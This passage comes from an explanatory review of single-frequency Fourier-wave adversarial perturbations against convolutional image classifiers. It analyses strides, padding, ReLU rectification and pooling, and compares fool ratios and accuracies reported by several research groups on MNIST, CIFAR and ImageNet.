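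Frequency 2 merges with its own partner, so the result depends on the wave's phase. The wave (1, 0, −1, 0, …) becomes (1, −1, 1, −1), but the same wave shifted by one pixel becomes (0, 0, 0, 0). In a layer with a stride, the gain therefore depends on phase for some frequencies.

Proposition 5 describes the singular vectors of a layer with stride s when N is divisible by s. Each can be a mixture of waves from one merging group, and is generally no longer a single wave. Two waves belong to the same group if both their vertical and horizontal frequencies differ by multiples of N/s, so on an image a group has s² members. The proof, in the conference paper's supplement, *Appendix of On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, expresses sampling in wave coordinates as a row of identity matrices, so the strengths of the merging waves add up. Each group then has one small matrix,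 with s² times as many columns as G(w), and its singular vectors give the proportions of the mixture.

*Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Senderovich, Bulatova and colleagues, 2022) later extended the formula of Sedghi and colleagues to strided layers. Its algorithm likewise collects the singular values from (N/s)² small matrices. Proposition 5 also covers average pooling, which is a strided convolution with equal weights, but not max pooling.

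An attacker can lose very little by using one wave instead of the best mixture. With the filter (−1, 2, −1) and a stride of 2, frequencies 1 and 3 enter the sum with factors of 0.59 and 3.41. The best mixture has the same proportions, and frequency 3 alone reaches 98.6% of the mixture's effect. The loss is largest when all the members of a group have equal gains. On an image, with a stride of s and the right phase and colours, the best single wave in a group always reaches at least 1/s of the group's largest singular value, which is half for a stride of 2.

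The guarantee weakens over a whole network because strides multiply. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-by-224 image to a 7-by-7 grid, a total stride of 32. If all its steps were linear, up to 1,024 frequencies would merge in each group, and a single wave would be guaranteed to reach only 1/32 of the maximum. Tsuzuku and Sato describe the most sensitive direction of a linear convolutional network as a combination of "a few" waves. Proposition 5 supports this for one layer with a small stride, but repeated strides allow much larger combinations.

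In practice the merged waves may remain fairly separate, because a layer has many filters. Each filter multiplies the merging waves by different factors, so several output channels together can distinguish waves that look identical in one. For one-dimensional layers with random weights, *Aliasing in Convnets* (Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the coupling between merging waves averages zero when the filter's width is a multiple of the stride, and that its variance shrinks as the number of filters grows. With 256 filters the variance is between 0.004 and 0.008, on a scale where the layer's average squared gain is 1. Training could strengthen or weaken this coupling.

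### Edges that do not wrap around

Most practical networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping its edges, so a wave ends abruptly at the border. With this padding, the filter (−1, 2, −1) turns (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0) into (2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 1). Only the last number is wrong; it would be 0 if the edges wrapped. On a 224-by-224 image, a 3-by-3 filter reaches over the edge at 892 of 50,176 positions, or 1.8%. On a 7-by-7 grid deep inside a network, it does so at 24 of 49 positions, or 49%.

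Sedghi and colleagues treat wrapping as an approximation to zero padding and call it standard in theoretical work. In *LFA applied to CNNs*, Van Betteray, Rottmann and Kahl (2025) tested the approximation on layers with 16 input and 16 output channels, using grids 4, 8 and 32 pixels wide. Wrapping and zero padding gave clearly different singular values on the smallest grid, and the difference shrank as the grid grew.

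Their test compared singular values but not singular vectors, which can change more. For the filter (−1, 2, −1) on eight pixels, zero padding lowers the largest gain only from 4 to 3.88. The pattern with this gain still alternates from pixel to pixel, but its height at the edges is about a third of its height at the center. The pure alternating wave has a gain of 3.77, which is 97% of the maximum. So the wave is no longer the exact optimum in this example, but an attacker would lose little by using it.

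### Why neighbouring frequencies behave alike

The propositions treat each frequency separately, so they would allow a network to be very sensitive at (8, 8) and robust at (8, 9). However, Tsuzuku and Sato observed that convolutional networks responded similarly to similar frequencies, which they attributed to the small size of the filters.

A 3-by-3 filter's nine weights determine its gain at all 50,176 frequencies of a 224-by-224 grid. The gain is a sum of nine terms, one for each weight. Raising the horizontal frequency by one leaves the middle column's terms unchanged and rotates the side columns' terms by 360°/N, where N is the grid's width in pixels. This is 11.25° for a width of 32 and 1.6° for a width of 224, so the gain can change only slightly from one frequency to the next. A filter as large as the image could have any gain at any frequency, except that the gains at mirror-image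 frequencies are linked.

The results of Haider and colleagues express the same restriction in one dimension. For a filter three pixels wide, the squared gains at five evenly spaced frequencies determine the squared gain at every other frequency, however long the signal is.

To illustrate the effect, Tsuzuku and Sato trained convolutional layers with 3-by-3 filters on 32-by-32 inputs. They trained each layer to maximize the ℓ2 norm of its output for a wave of one target frequency, either (8, 8), (8, 16), (12, 12) or (16, 16). They then measured the output norm for the other frequencies and found that each layer also responded to those near its target.

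The gain formula shows how broad such a response must be. Among single filters whose squared weights add up to 1, the one with the largest gain at (16, 16) has weights of 1/3 and −1/3 in a small chessboard pattern. Its gain is 3 at that frequency, and it keeps 97.5% of that gain at (15, 15), 65% at (12, 12) and 11% at (8, 8). The experiment thus confirms a consequence of the algebra for single layers, but it does not show that layers trained to classify photographs prefer any particular frequency.

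The restriction loosens with depth. Without nonlinear steps, two 3-by-3 layers act like one 5-by-5 layer, and fifteen act like one 31-by-31 layer, which is almost as wide as a CIFAR-10 picture. At that depth, the size of the filters no longer forces neighbouring frequencies to have similar gains, but they often still do because each layer's gain varies smoothly with frequency. Applying the chessboard filter fifteen times would give a much sharper peak than applying it once, but the gain at (15, 15) would still be 68% of the gain at (16, 16).

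## From a disturbed layer to a changed label

The propositions about linear convolution concern how much a layer's output changes, but the predicted label depends only on which class has the highest score. Suppose a network scores a photograph 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for ship. A perturbation that raises all three scores by 5 changes the output by 8.7 in the ℓ2 norm, and the label is still cat. A perturbation that raises only the dog score by 2.5 changes the output by just 2.5, but the label becomes dog.

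Tsuzuku and Sato conceded that the linear approximation might not hold well in deep networks, but wrote that they could still expect waves to disturb the hidden layers. They relied on experiments for the effect on labels.

### What the propositions leave open

The propositions determine the form of the singular vectors but not their order. Every frequency has some singular vectors, so they include harmless waves as well as harmful ones. Even a layer that erased all stripes and kept only uniform brightness would satisfy the propositions.

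*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) uses experiments and theory for linear networks to argue that training makes convolutional networks most sensitive to the frequencies that are common in the training images. The theory suggests that this tendency is stronger in deeper networks. Even at the right frequency, the attack may miss the worst pattern, because it weights the three colours equally, while a singular vector can weight them in any proportion.

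The propositions also assume wrap-around edges instead of the usual zero padding. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) proves an upper limit on the largest gain of a zero-padded layer, calculated from the layer's gains with wrap-around edges and a correction factor. For a 3-by-3 filter, the correction is about 0.5% on a 224-pixel grid and at least 18% on a 7-pixel grid.

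*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) compares the two kinds of padding in every convolutional layer of ResNet18 and finds that their largest gains are quite similar. The difference grows with filter size. Padding therefore has little effect on the size of the gains, at least in the early layers. Neither result covers the pattern that a layer amplifies most.

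### A linear network that no wave can fool

Many networks end in global average pooling, which averages each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions. The class scores are then weighted sums of these averages. ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 both work this way, as Azulay and Weiss (2018) mention in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* Adding this last step to the linear argument produces an awkward result, which Tsuzuku and Sato do not discuss:

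1. A wave of frequency w enters a network of stride-1 convolutions with wrapped edges and no ReLUs.
2. Each layer changes only the wave's strength and phase, so the last layer's output changes by a wave of frequency w in every channel.
3. Unless w is (0, 0), this wave completes a whole number of cycles and averages to zero.
4. The channel averages stay the same, and so do the class scores.

The wave still averages to zero after a filter with a large gain. For example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) quadruples the finest wave, turning 1, −1, 1, −1 into 4, −4, 4, −4.

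Such a network would also be useless as a classifier. The photograph's own frequencies would vanish in the same way, so the scores would depend only on the image's average red, green and blue, and shuffling the pixels would not change the prediction.

Strides let some waves through, because sampling can turn a wave into a constant. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) gives the formula for a stride of 2, in which the average after sampling combines the original average with the strength of the highest-frequency wave. For a total stride of s, waves become indistinguishable after sampling when their frequencies differ by multiples of N/s, so a wave becomes a constant only if its frequencies i and j are both multiples of N/s.

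With N = 224 and a total stride of 32, as in ResNet-50, N/s is 7. The linear network could react to stripes at (0, 7) or (14, 21) but not at (0, 8). It could react to only 1,024 of the 50,176 frequencies, about 2%, including (0, 0). The effect of these waves also depends on their position. With a stride of 2, moving the alternating wave by one pixel changes the resulting constant from 1 to −1 and reverses its effect on every score.

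The linear argument cannot by itself explain the errors of real networks. If it could, their sensitivity maps would show isolated dots seven steps apart. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues found a large area around the lowest frequencies in which waves with an ℓ2 norm of 40 raised the test error to at least 95%. Their ImageNet network was ResNet-50, which has both global average pooling and a total stride of 32.

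Two exceptions weaken the result slightly. First, zero padding prevents exact cancellation. In the earlier example, the filter (−1, 2, −1) produced (2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 1) with zero-padded edges, which averages 0.125. On a row of 224 pixels the same stripes average only 0.004, but the effect is larger on the small grids deep inside a network. Second, the result does not cover networks such as VGG16, which normally end in fully connected layers. Those layers can give each position its own weight, so a wave need not cancel.

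### How a ReLU turns stripes into a shift

ReLUs break the cancellation in two ways. The first occurs even when the perturbation doesn't change which ReLUs are active. A ReLU network is linear around any one image, but each ReLU passes some positions and blocks others, and the average of a wave over the passed positions is usually not zero. The sign of that average depends on the photograph and on where the stripes fall, so this effect would push different images in different directions.

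The second way is rectification, and it pushes in one direction. Take a channel whose value is zero everywhere and add the wave A cos θ. The ReLU keeps the crests and replaces the troughs with zero. The average over a full cycle is then

(1/2π) ∫ A cos θ dθ = A/π ≈ 0.32A,

with the integral running over the positive half of the cycle, from −π/2 to π/2. The oscillation has become a constant shift, and global average pooling passes a constant shift on to the class scores.

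Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024) described this step for one-dimensional signals in *DC is all you need*. ("DC" is the engineers' term for the constant part of a signal.) They passed a cosine through a filter with gain b, then a ReLU, then an average, and obtained b/π. Since the gain depends on the input's frequency, the output does too. They also built an untrained network from a single filter with two random weights, and its one output number was enough to separate waves of about 3, 5 and 10 cycles per second. In a trained network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor, they found a prominent constant in all the layer outputs they examined. Average pooling removed the faster oscillations and left the constant.

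Rectification is presumably useful for photographs as well. A network that averages over all positions needs some way to detect that an image contains a lot of fur or brickwork, and the average of a rectified filter response provides one. Adding stripes at a suitable frequency would increase the same average.

*Image classification in frequency domain with 2SReLU* (2020) shows with sine waves that a ReLU weakens the wave and adds a constant and even harmonics, which are waves at two, four and six times the original frequency. By direct calculation, the constant accounts for 41% of the squared ℓ2 norm of the output, the original frequency for 50% and the second harmonic for 9%. When the original frequency is above a quarter of the sampling rate, the harmonics are too fine for the grid, so they alias to lower frequencies.

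Rectification also explains why the position of the stripes may matter little. With eight pixels per cycle, the average after the ReLU lies between 0.30A and 0.33A wherever the stripes begin. With four pixels per cycle, it lies between 0.25A and 0.35A. The linear aliasing effect, by contrast, changes sign when the stripes move by half a cycle.

The shift disappears if the channel starts far enough from zero. Let its value before the wave be 2A. The wave then moves it between A and 3A, the ReLU changes nothing, and the average is still 2A. At −2A the ReLU blocks everything, with or without the wave. For a starting value b between −A and A, integrating over the part of the cycle that the ReLU lets through gives a shift of

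(√(A² − b²) + b arccos(−b/A))/π − max(b, 0).

| Value before the wave | −2A | −A | −A/2 | 0 | A/2 | A | 2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the average after the ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.11A | 0.32A | 0.11A | 0 | 0 |

In a photograph, the value before the ReLU varies from place to place, and rectification produces a shift only where that value lies within A of zero. As a simple model, suppose the values are spread evenly from −R to R, where R is larger than A, and are unrelated to the position of the stripes. Averaging the formula over this range gives a shift of A²/(8R), so doubling the strength of the wave quadruples the shift.

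Any other perturbation that averages to zero, including random noise, also causes a shift in this model. As long as no value exceeds R, the shift is proportional to the perturbation's mean square at the ReLU. The linear argument therefore helps explain changed labels, because among perturbations of equal ℓ2 norm, the leading singular vector has the largest mean square at the ReLU and so causes the largest shift. The filter (−1, 2, −1) multiplies the mean square of random noise by 6, the sum of its squared weights. It multiplies that of the finest wave by 16 and that of a wave with one cycle every eight pixels by 0.34. At equal norm, the finest wave therefore causes 2.7 times as large a shift as noise, and the coarse wave causes only 6% as large a shift.

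This model covers one layer. A filter in the next layer multiplies the constant shift by the sum of its weights, which Absum penalises during training. A filter whose weights sum to zero, such as (−1, 2, −1), removes the shift, but the remaining oscillation can produce a new one at the next ReLU. For the label to change, the final layer must turn the shifts into a higher score for another class than for the original one. If rectification is the main cause, the shifts should be similar for most photographs, and one wave should push many of them towards the same few classes.

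Strides make the shift less regular. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a single bright pixel is blurred with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and every second value is kept. Depending on where the pixel was, the result is (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0). Both add up to 8, so the blurring has kept aliasing from changing the total. A threshold that sets everything below 5 to zero then leaves totals of 0 and 6, respectively. In a linear system, enough blurring before each stride would make the totals independent of position, but a nonlinear step can make them depend on it again.

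### Max pooling

In tests on small images, Tsuzuku and Sato found that LeNet and DenseNet were more robust to the attack overall than WideResNet and VGG. They attributed the difference to max pooling, a nonlinear operation that mixes frequencies and that their propositions do not cover.

Their own figures only partly fit this explanation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack changed 83.4% of LeNet's predictions and 72.3% of DenseNet's, compared with 93.7% for WideResNet and 95.8% for VGG. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, it changed more of DenseNet's predictions (56.9%) than of WideResNet's (48.1%). On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it changed none of VGG's predictions. Random noise changed none of them either, so VGG may simply have given every image the same label.

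The network designs are a bigger problem for the max-pooling explanation. Standard VGG has max pooling between its blocks, while DenseNet has average pooling there. If max pooling provided the protection, VGG should have been the more robust of the two. Tsuzuku and Sato do not specify the pooling layers in their versions.

Mixing frequencies does not necessarily protect a network. Max pooling over pairs of pixels turns the wave (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0), which averages zero, into (1, 0, 1, 0), which averages 0.5. Average pooling would give (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and keep the average at zero. Max pooling therefore rectifies the wave as a ReLU does. It does so even when the starting values are positive, because adding 10 to both pixels in a pair adds 10 to their maximum and leaves the shift at 0.5. The shift is smaller where the photograph varies more within a block than the wave does, since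 the photograph then determines which pixel is largest.

*Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020) provides independent evidence that pooling affects how networks treat frequencies. The researchers trained networks on artificial data in which a single direction separated the classes, and used Fourier waves as some of these directions. The networks' accuracy depended strongly on the wave's frequency, and removing all the pooling layers evened out the accuracy across frequencies. This experiment measured how well networks learn from a wave, not how easily a wave misleads them. The paper also illustrates the effect with a linear pooling layer, so the effect does not require the nonlinearity of max pooling. Training two copies of a network that differ only in their type of pooling would test the conjecture directly, but Tsuzuku and Sato did not do this.

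### Following the wave through the layers

In an appendix, Yin and colleagues ran clean and perturbed images through a WideResNet and measured the ℓ2 distance between the two outputs at five depths: the first convolutional layer, each of the three residual blocks, and the class scores. For each depth, they averaged the distance over many images at each frequency to make a sensitivity map. A sixth map shows the test error. They made all six maps for normal training and for four alternatives: training with Gaussian noise, adversarial training, training with noise that has the same frequencies as fog, and AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations.

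The map for the first layer is nearly a direct measurement of gain, if it is recorded before any ReLU. Because convolution is linear, the difference between the two outputs is just the filtered wave, apart from any clipping of pixel values. The later maps include the effects of the ReLUs and depend on the photographs. Comparing the first map with the last can show whether a network's sensitive frequencies are simply the ones that its first layer amplifies. Yin and colleagues published the maps without describing how the pattern changes from layer to layer.

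Distances in these maps are not comparable between depths, because layers differ in size and in the scale of their values. Only the pattern within each map is informative. The map for the class scores also counts changes that raise all scores together without changing the label. Most importantly for rectification, a single distance combines the constant shift of a channel with the oscillation around it. Recording the change in each channel's average separately would show at which layer, if any, the stripes become a constant shift.

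## What was measured across networks and datasets

Tsuzuku and Sato tested the attack on six datasets. Five contain images 28 or 32 pixels wide: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On each of these they trained LeNet (a small convolutional network from the 1990s), three deeper convolutional networks (WideResNet, VGG and DenseNet) and, for comparison, a fully connected network. The sixth dataset was ImageNet, for which they trained GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, VGG16 and DenseNet-121.

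The single-frequency perturbations had an ℓ∞ norm of at most 30/255 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and at most 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet tests used limits of both 10/255 and 20/255.

### Choosing the frequency

Tsuzuku and Sato first made a sensitivity map for each network. For every frequency, they drew a random batch of images, classified it with and without the wave, and recorded the fool ratio in the map. A map for 32-pixel images has 1,024 cells, one for each frequency. They then took the frequency with the highest value and measured its fool ratio again. For the small images, they chose a frequency for each pair of dataset and network. For ImageNet, they averaged the maps of the four networks and used one frequency for all of them.

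The highest fool ratio in such a map tends to be too high, because each value is a noisy estimate from one batch and the highest is likely to include an upward error. If a batch has 128 images, the number Tsuzuku and Sato used in training on the small datasets, a true fool ratio of 80% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. They report that VGG and WideResNet came close to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100 in the maps. Their final results for these networks are 72.2% and 82.3% on CIFAR-10, and 95.8% and 93.7% on CIFAR-100. The final results are better estimates, though they may be slightly below what the best wave could achieve, since the highest value in a noisy map is not always at the best frequency.

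### Small images

The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed under the chosen wave. The numbers in brackets are for random noise within the same ℓ∞ limit.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30/255 | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30/255 | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
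| SVHN, 30/255 | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
| CIFAR-100, 10/255 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |

The results are clearest for CIFAR-10, where the wave changed nine to thirteen times as many predictions as noise did. On CIFAR-100, both the wave and noise changed more predictions than on CIFAR-10. Classifiers with 100 classes make less confident predictions, and a small perturbation is enough to change many of them.

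Tsuzuku and Sato wrote that some networks fell almost to the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Their tables contain no accuracies, but the fool ratio sets limits on them. Accuracy falls by no more than the fool ratio, because a correct prediction cannot become wrong without changing. Accuracy afterwards is at most the share of unchanged labels plus the original error rate, because every correctly classified image has either kept its label or switched from a wrong one. Yin and colleagues trained a WideResNet of the same depth and width, which classified 96.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. If Tsuzuku and Sato's network was equally accurate, the wave reduced its accuracy to between 14% and 21%, which is still somewhat better than guessing.

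### The odd results

A wave of 30/255 changed few predictions by three of the four MNIST networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspected that MNIST is so uniform and easy that networks learn the true signal better. Clipping may also have weakened the attack. Most of an MNIST image is pure black, and a black pixel cannot become darker, so clipping removes the negative half of the wave there and halves its amplitude at the original frequency. Clipping cannot be the whole explanation, because Fashion-MNIST images also have black backgrounds and the attack changed 83.7% of VGG's predictions on them.

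A stronger wave does lower accuracy on MNIST. Kanai and colleagues tested a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, using a perturbation size of 80/255. Its accuracy was 99.2% on clean digits and 98.4% on average over all frequencies, but 80.5% at the worst frequency.

On MNIST, random noise changed 55.8% of WideResNet's predictions but at most 0.1% of those of the other three networks. Tsuzuku and Sato do not comment on this difference. WideResNet evidently reacted to almost any disturbance of the digits, so its fool ratio of 90.2% under the wave is weak evidence of a special sensitivity to waves. A ratio near 90% would also result if the network gave every disturbed digit the same label, since each of the ten digits makes up about a tenth of the data. Retraining the network from a different random start would show whether the result comes from its design or from one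 unlucky training run.

VGG on SVHN has the opposite problem. Its predictions never changed, possibly because it gave every image the same label. Tsuzuku and Sato do not report this, but Kanai and colleagues saw it in their own SVHN experiments. With some training settings, their networks labeled every image "1", which is correct for about 20% of SVHN images with or without a perturbation. Kanai and colleagues left these networks out of their tables. If VGG failed in the same way, its 0.0% is not evidence of robustness.

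On MNIST, VGG changed 0.0% of its predictions under noise and 0.1% under the wave. These rates resemble those of a classifier that gives every image the same answer, but they probably have another cause, because such a classifier would never change a prediction.

### One wave for four ImageNet networks

On ImageNet a single pattern had to work for every image and every network. These are the fool ratios in per cent:

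| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Smooth wave (SFA), 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Signed wave (SSFA), 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 16.7 |
| Smooth wave (SFA), 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |
| Signed wave (SSFA), 20/255 | 74.1 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 62.5 |

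The smooth wave changed 40% of predictions at 10/255 and 68% at 20/255, averaged over the four networks. A frequency chosen separately for each network might have changed more predictions.

At equal ℓ∞ size, the noise has an ℓ2 norm about 18% lower than the wave's, which puts it at a disadvantage. But in the table, noise of 20/255 changed fewer than half as many predictions as a smooth wave of 10/255 on all four networks, even though its ℓ2 norm was about 1.6 times as large. How the changes are arranged therefore matters much more than their total size.

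Taking the sign of the wave helped mainly against GoogLeNet, where the fool ratio rose by 9.5 points at 10/255 and by 11.8 points at 20/255. On the other networks, the change ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.6, and the only two losses were at 20/255, on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Taking the sign strengthens the wave's component at the original frequency, which should raise the fool ratio if a stronger wave always changes more labels. But it also adds other frequencies, which may have partly counteracted the main one on these two networks. However, the losses are small, and Tsuzuku and Sato do not report the number of test images or the variation between training runs.

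### Measurements of accuracy

Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet rather than how often predicted labels changed. Their normally trained ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of clean images correctly. Waves with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7 could reduce accuracy to below 30%, and certain waves with a norm of 24 reduced it to below 10%. These norms probably correspond to amplitudes of about 25/255 and 39/255.

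Accuracy cannot fall by more than the fool ratio, so these waves must have changed more than 46% and 66% of the predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato measured fool ratios of 38.7% at 10/255 and 68.5% at 20/255 on their own ResNet-50. The results agree well, considering that the groups trained their networks separately and that Yin and colleagues gave each wave a random sign.

Kanai and colleagues provide the most complete accuracy figures for small images, because they tested every frequency. As a baseline for their defence, they trained networks without any penalty on the weights. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and the four-layer network described above for the other two datasets. They state in their appendix that the wave sizes are ℓ∞ norms.

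| Dataset and ℓ∞ size | Clean accuracy (%) | Average over all frequencies (%) | Worst frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80/255 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 80/255 | 89.4 | 72.8 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 10/255 | 93.5 | 66.6 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10/255 | 71.9 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| SVHN, 10/255 | 96.2 | 90.7 | 58.5 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst wave cut accuracy by 82 points, leaving the network barely better than guessing. The fool ratio was therefore at least 82%, about the same as Tsuzuku and Sato's result for WideResNet at the same size. Choosing the minimum of 1,024 measurements exaggerates the damage very little, because with 10,000 test images the standard error at this accuracy is only 0.3 points. However, Kanai and colleagues trained each network only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

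The average column shows how much accuracy falls when an attacker picks a frequency at random. On CIFAR-10 the drop is 27 points, compared with 82 for an attacker who knows the most damaging frequency. On SVHN the average drop is only 5 points. With equally strong waves and the same network design, SVHN is therefore much more robust than CIFAR-10. The two look about equally vulnerable in Tsuzuku and Sato's table because the waves used on SVHN were three times as strong.

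### Single pixels and hundreds of directions

Tsuzuku and Sato also tested whether waves describe the sensitive directions better than pixels do. As a control, they added the full 255 steps to one pixel at a time, clipped the result, and measured the fool ratio for each pixel position. It was almost 0% in all settings.

This control is stronger on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, a wave of 10/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 390 brightness steps over the three channels. Turning a black pixel white has a norm of 442, and most pixels change by less because they do not start out black, so the pixel and wave perturbations are roughly similar in size. On SVHN, the wave of 30/255 has a norm of about 1,180, so part of its advantage comes from its size.

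From the maps, Tsuzuku and Sato concluded that a network is sensitive to hundreds of perpendicular directions regardless of the image. Earlier work had found tens. Each cell of a 32-by-32 map tests a separate direction, even though the cells for (i, j) and (N − i, N − j) contain the same stripes in two positions. The patterns in these two cells are cos θ − sin θ and cos θ + sin θ, which are perpendicular because their product, cos 2θ, adds up to zero over the image. Together, the 1,024 cells cover all grey patterns of that size.

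Tsuzuku and Sato do not define how high a fool ratio must be for a direction to count as sensitive. The averages reported by Kanai and colleagues allow an independent check. On CIFAR-10, the 1,024 frequencies lowered accuracy by 26.9 points on average and by 81.8 at most. Let p be the share of frequencies that lowered accuracy by 10 points or more. Each of these lowered it by at most 81.8 points and each of the others by less than 10, so 26.9 is less than 81.8p + 10(1 − p), and p must exceed 23.5%. At least 241 frequencies therefore lowered accuracy by 10 points or more, which supports the claim of hundreds of sensitive directions, at least for this network.

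Perpendicular directions need not be independent weaknesses. Many of the waves could disturb the same few filters and push images towards the same classes.

### Which frequencies do the most damage

The two original papers appear to disagree about which frequencies are harmful. Tsuzuku and Sato wrote that ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies. According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, a normally trained network is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

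Tsuzuku and Sato's maps place the highest frequencies at the centre and the lowest in the corners, whereas those of Yin and colleagues place the lowest frequency at the centre, so comparing the maps directly is misleading. On a 224-pixel image, frequency (8, 8) is close to a corner in the first layout and eight cells diagonally from the centre in the second. Adding 112 to both coordinates, then subtracting 224 from any result above 223, converts one layout into the other.

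The range of the maps explains most of the disagreement on ImageNet. The main map of Yin and colleagues covers a square of 63 by 63 cells around the lowest frequency, which is only 8% of all cells. It ends at 31 cycles across the image in each direction, out of a maximum of 112, so even its highest frequencies are in the lower third of the full range along each axis. The map leaves out the finest patterns, so it is not evidence against the finding that they do less harm.

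Yin and colleagues' map made with a norm of 40 covers the whole frequency range, and its area of highest error surrounds the low frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato similarly described their ImageNet networks as relatively robust to high-frequency noise and sensitive to low and middle frequencies. Any remaining disagreement on ImageNet is about where the sensitive region begins and ends.

Tsuzuku and Sato's remark about middle frequencies refers to ImageNet. For small datasets such as CIFAR-10, they report only that most networks had some sensitive regions. The difference in amplitude also matters here, since Yin and colleagues probably used 45/255 and Tsuzuku and Sato used 10/255. Stronger waves enlarge the sensitive area of a map even if the network is the same. If one wave changes half of the predictions at 8/255 and another needs 20/255 to do the same, a map made at 10/255 would show a clear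 contrast between them. At 45/255, both might change nearly all predictions, which would remove the contrast.

There are also signs that CIFAR-10 networks really are more sensitive to fine patterns. Kanai and colleagues report that the frequency (17, 17), for example, harmed two networks trained with standard weight penalties. On a 32-pixel image, this frequency mirrors (15, 15), which is almost the finest pattern the image can hold. Stripes two pixels apart can make up much of the detail in such a small photograph, but they are much finer than most of the visible structure in a 224-pixel photograph.

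The choice between fool ratio and error rate probably contributes least. Where a wave has no effect, an error map shows the clean error rate (23.8% for the ImageNet network of Yin and colleagues), while a map of fool ratios shows 0%. This changes the colours and the apparent contrast, but a wave that changes many more predictions than another will usually cause more errors as well.

Krishnamachari and colleagues measured sensitivity without choosing a wave size. They computed the gradient of the training error with respect to the input, which describes the effect of extremely small changes, then converted it into wave coordinates and calculated the share of its squared length in each frequency band. Averages over 1,000 images per dataset showed that networks were consistently more sensitive to some frequencies than others, though normally trained ImageNet networks were generally sensitive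 to a wide range. ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN had different profiles, so a sensitivity map from one dataset is a poor predictor of sensitivity on another.

Tsuzuku and Sato also used the gradient to check the original maps. They computed fast gradient sign perturbations for test images and averaged their strength at each frequency. Nearly all of the strength lay in the regions the maps marked as sensitive, and those regions varied with the dataset and the network. They took this as evidence against the common belief that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency patterns. Yin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a stronger attack that takes many gradient steps. Against a normally trained network, the attack's perturbations were spread evenly over the frequencies.

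### Later maps

Researchers have continued to make sensitivity maps, mostly in the format of Yin and colleagues. Two early examples show that maps can differ greatly between networks of the same general type, in this case vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) used 1,000 ImageNet images and found low sensitivity in a transformer and in BiT, a large convolutional network. One possible reason it gives is that both had first been trained on a larger dataset. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) used the whole validation set, the norm of 15.7 and the same 63-by-63 square, and found that a normally trained transformer was highly sensitive to the high frequencies in that square.

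In September 2026, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato still used the method in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, applying it to ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after removing most of the networks' weights. Such maps show error rates for specially trained networks. No one appears to have repeated Tsuzuku and Sato's fool-ratio tests on classifiers from 2025 or 2026, so their percentages describe networks from 2018.

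## Is convolution or training responsible?

Tsuzuku and Sato attributed the sensitivity to network design. Because waves are natural directions for a convolutional layer, they expected convolutional networks to react strongly to some of them. But their results show that design cannot be the only cause. A single wave changed 72.3% of DenseNet's predictions on CIFAR-100 but only 0.2% on MNIST, even though the MNIST wave was three times as strong.

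### What each explanation predicts

If convolution makes classifiers vulnerable to single-frequency perturbations, a network without convolution should not be especially sensitive to any one frequency. Retraining a convolutional network could change which frequencies it is most sensitive to, but the perturbations that affect it most would still be waves.

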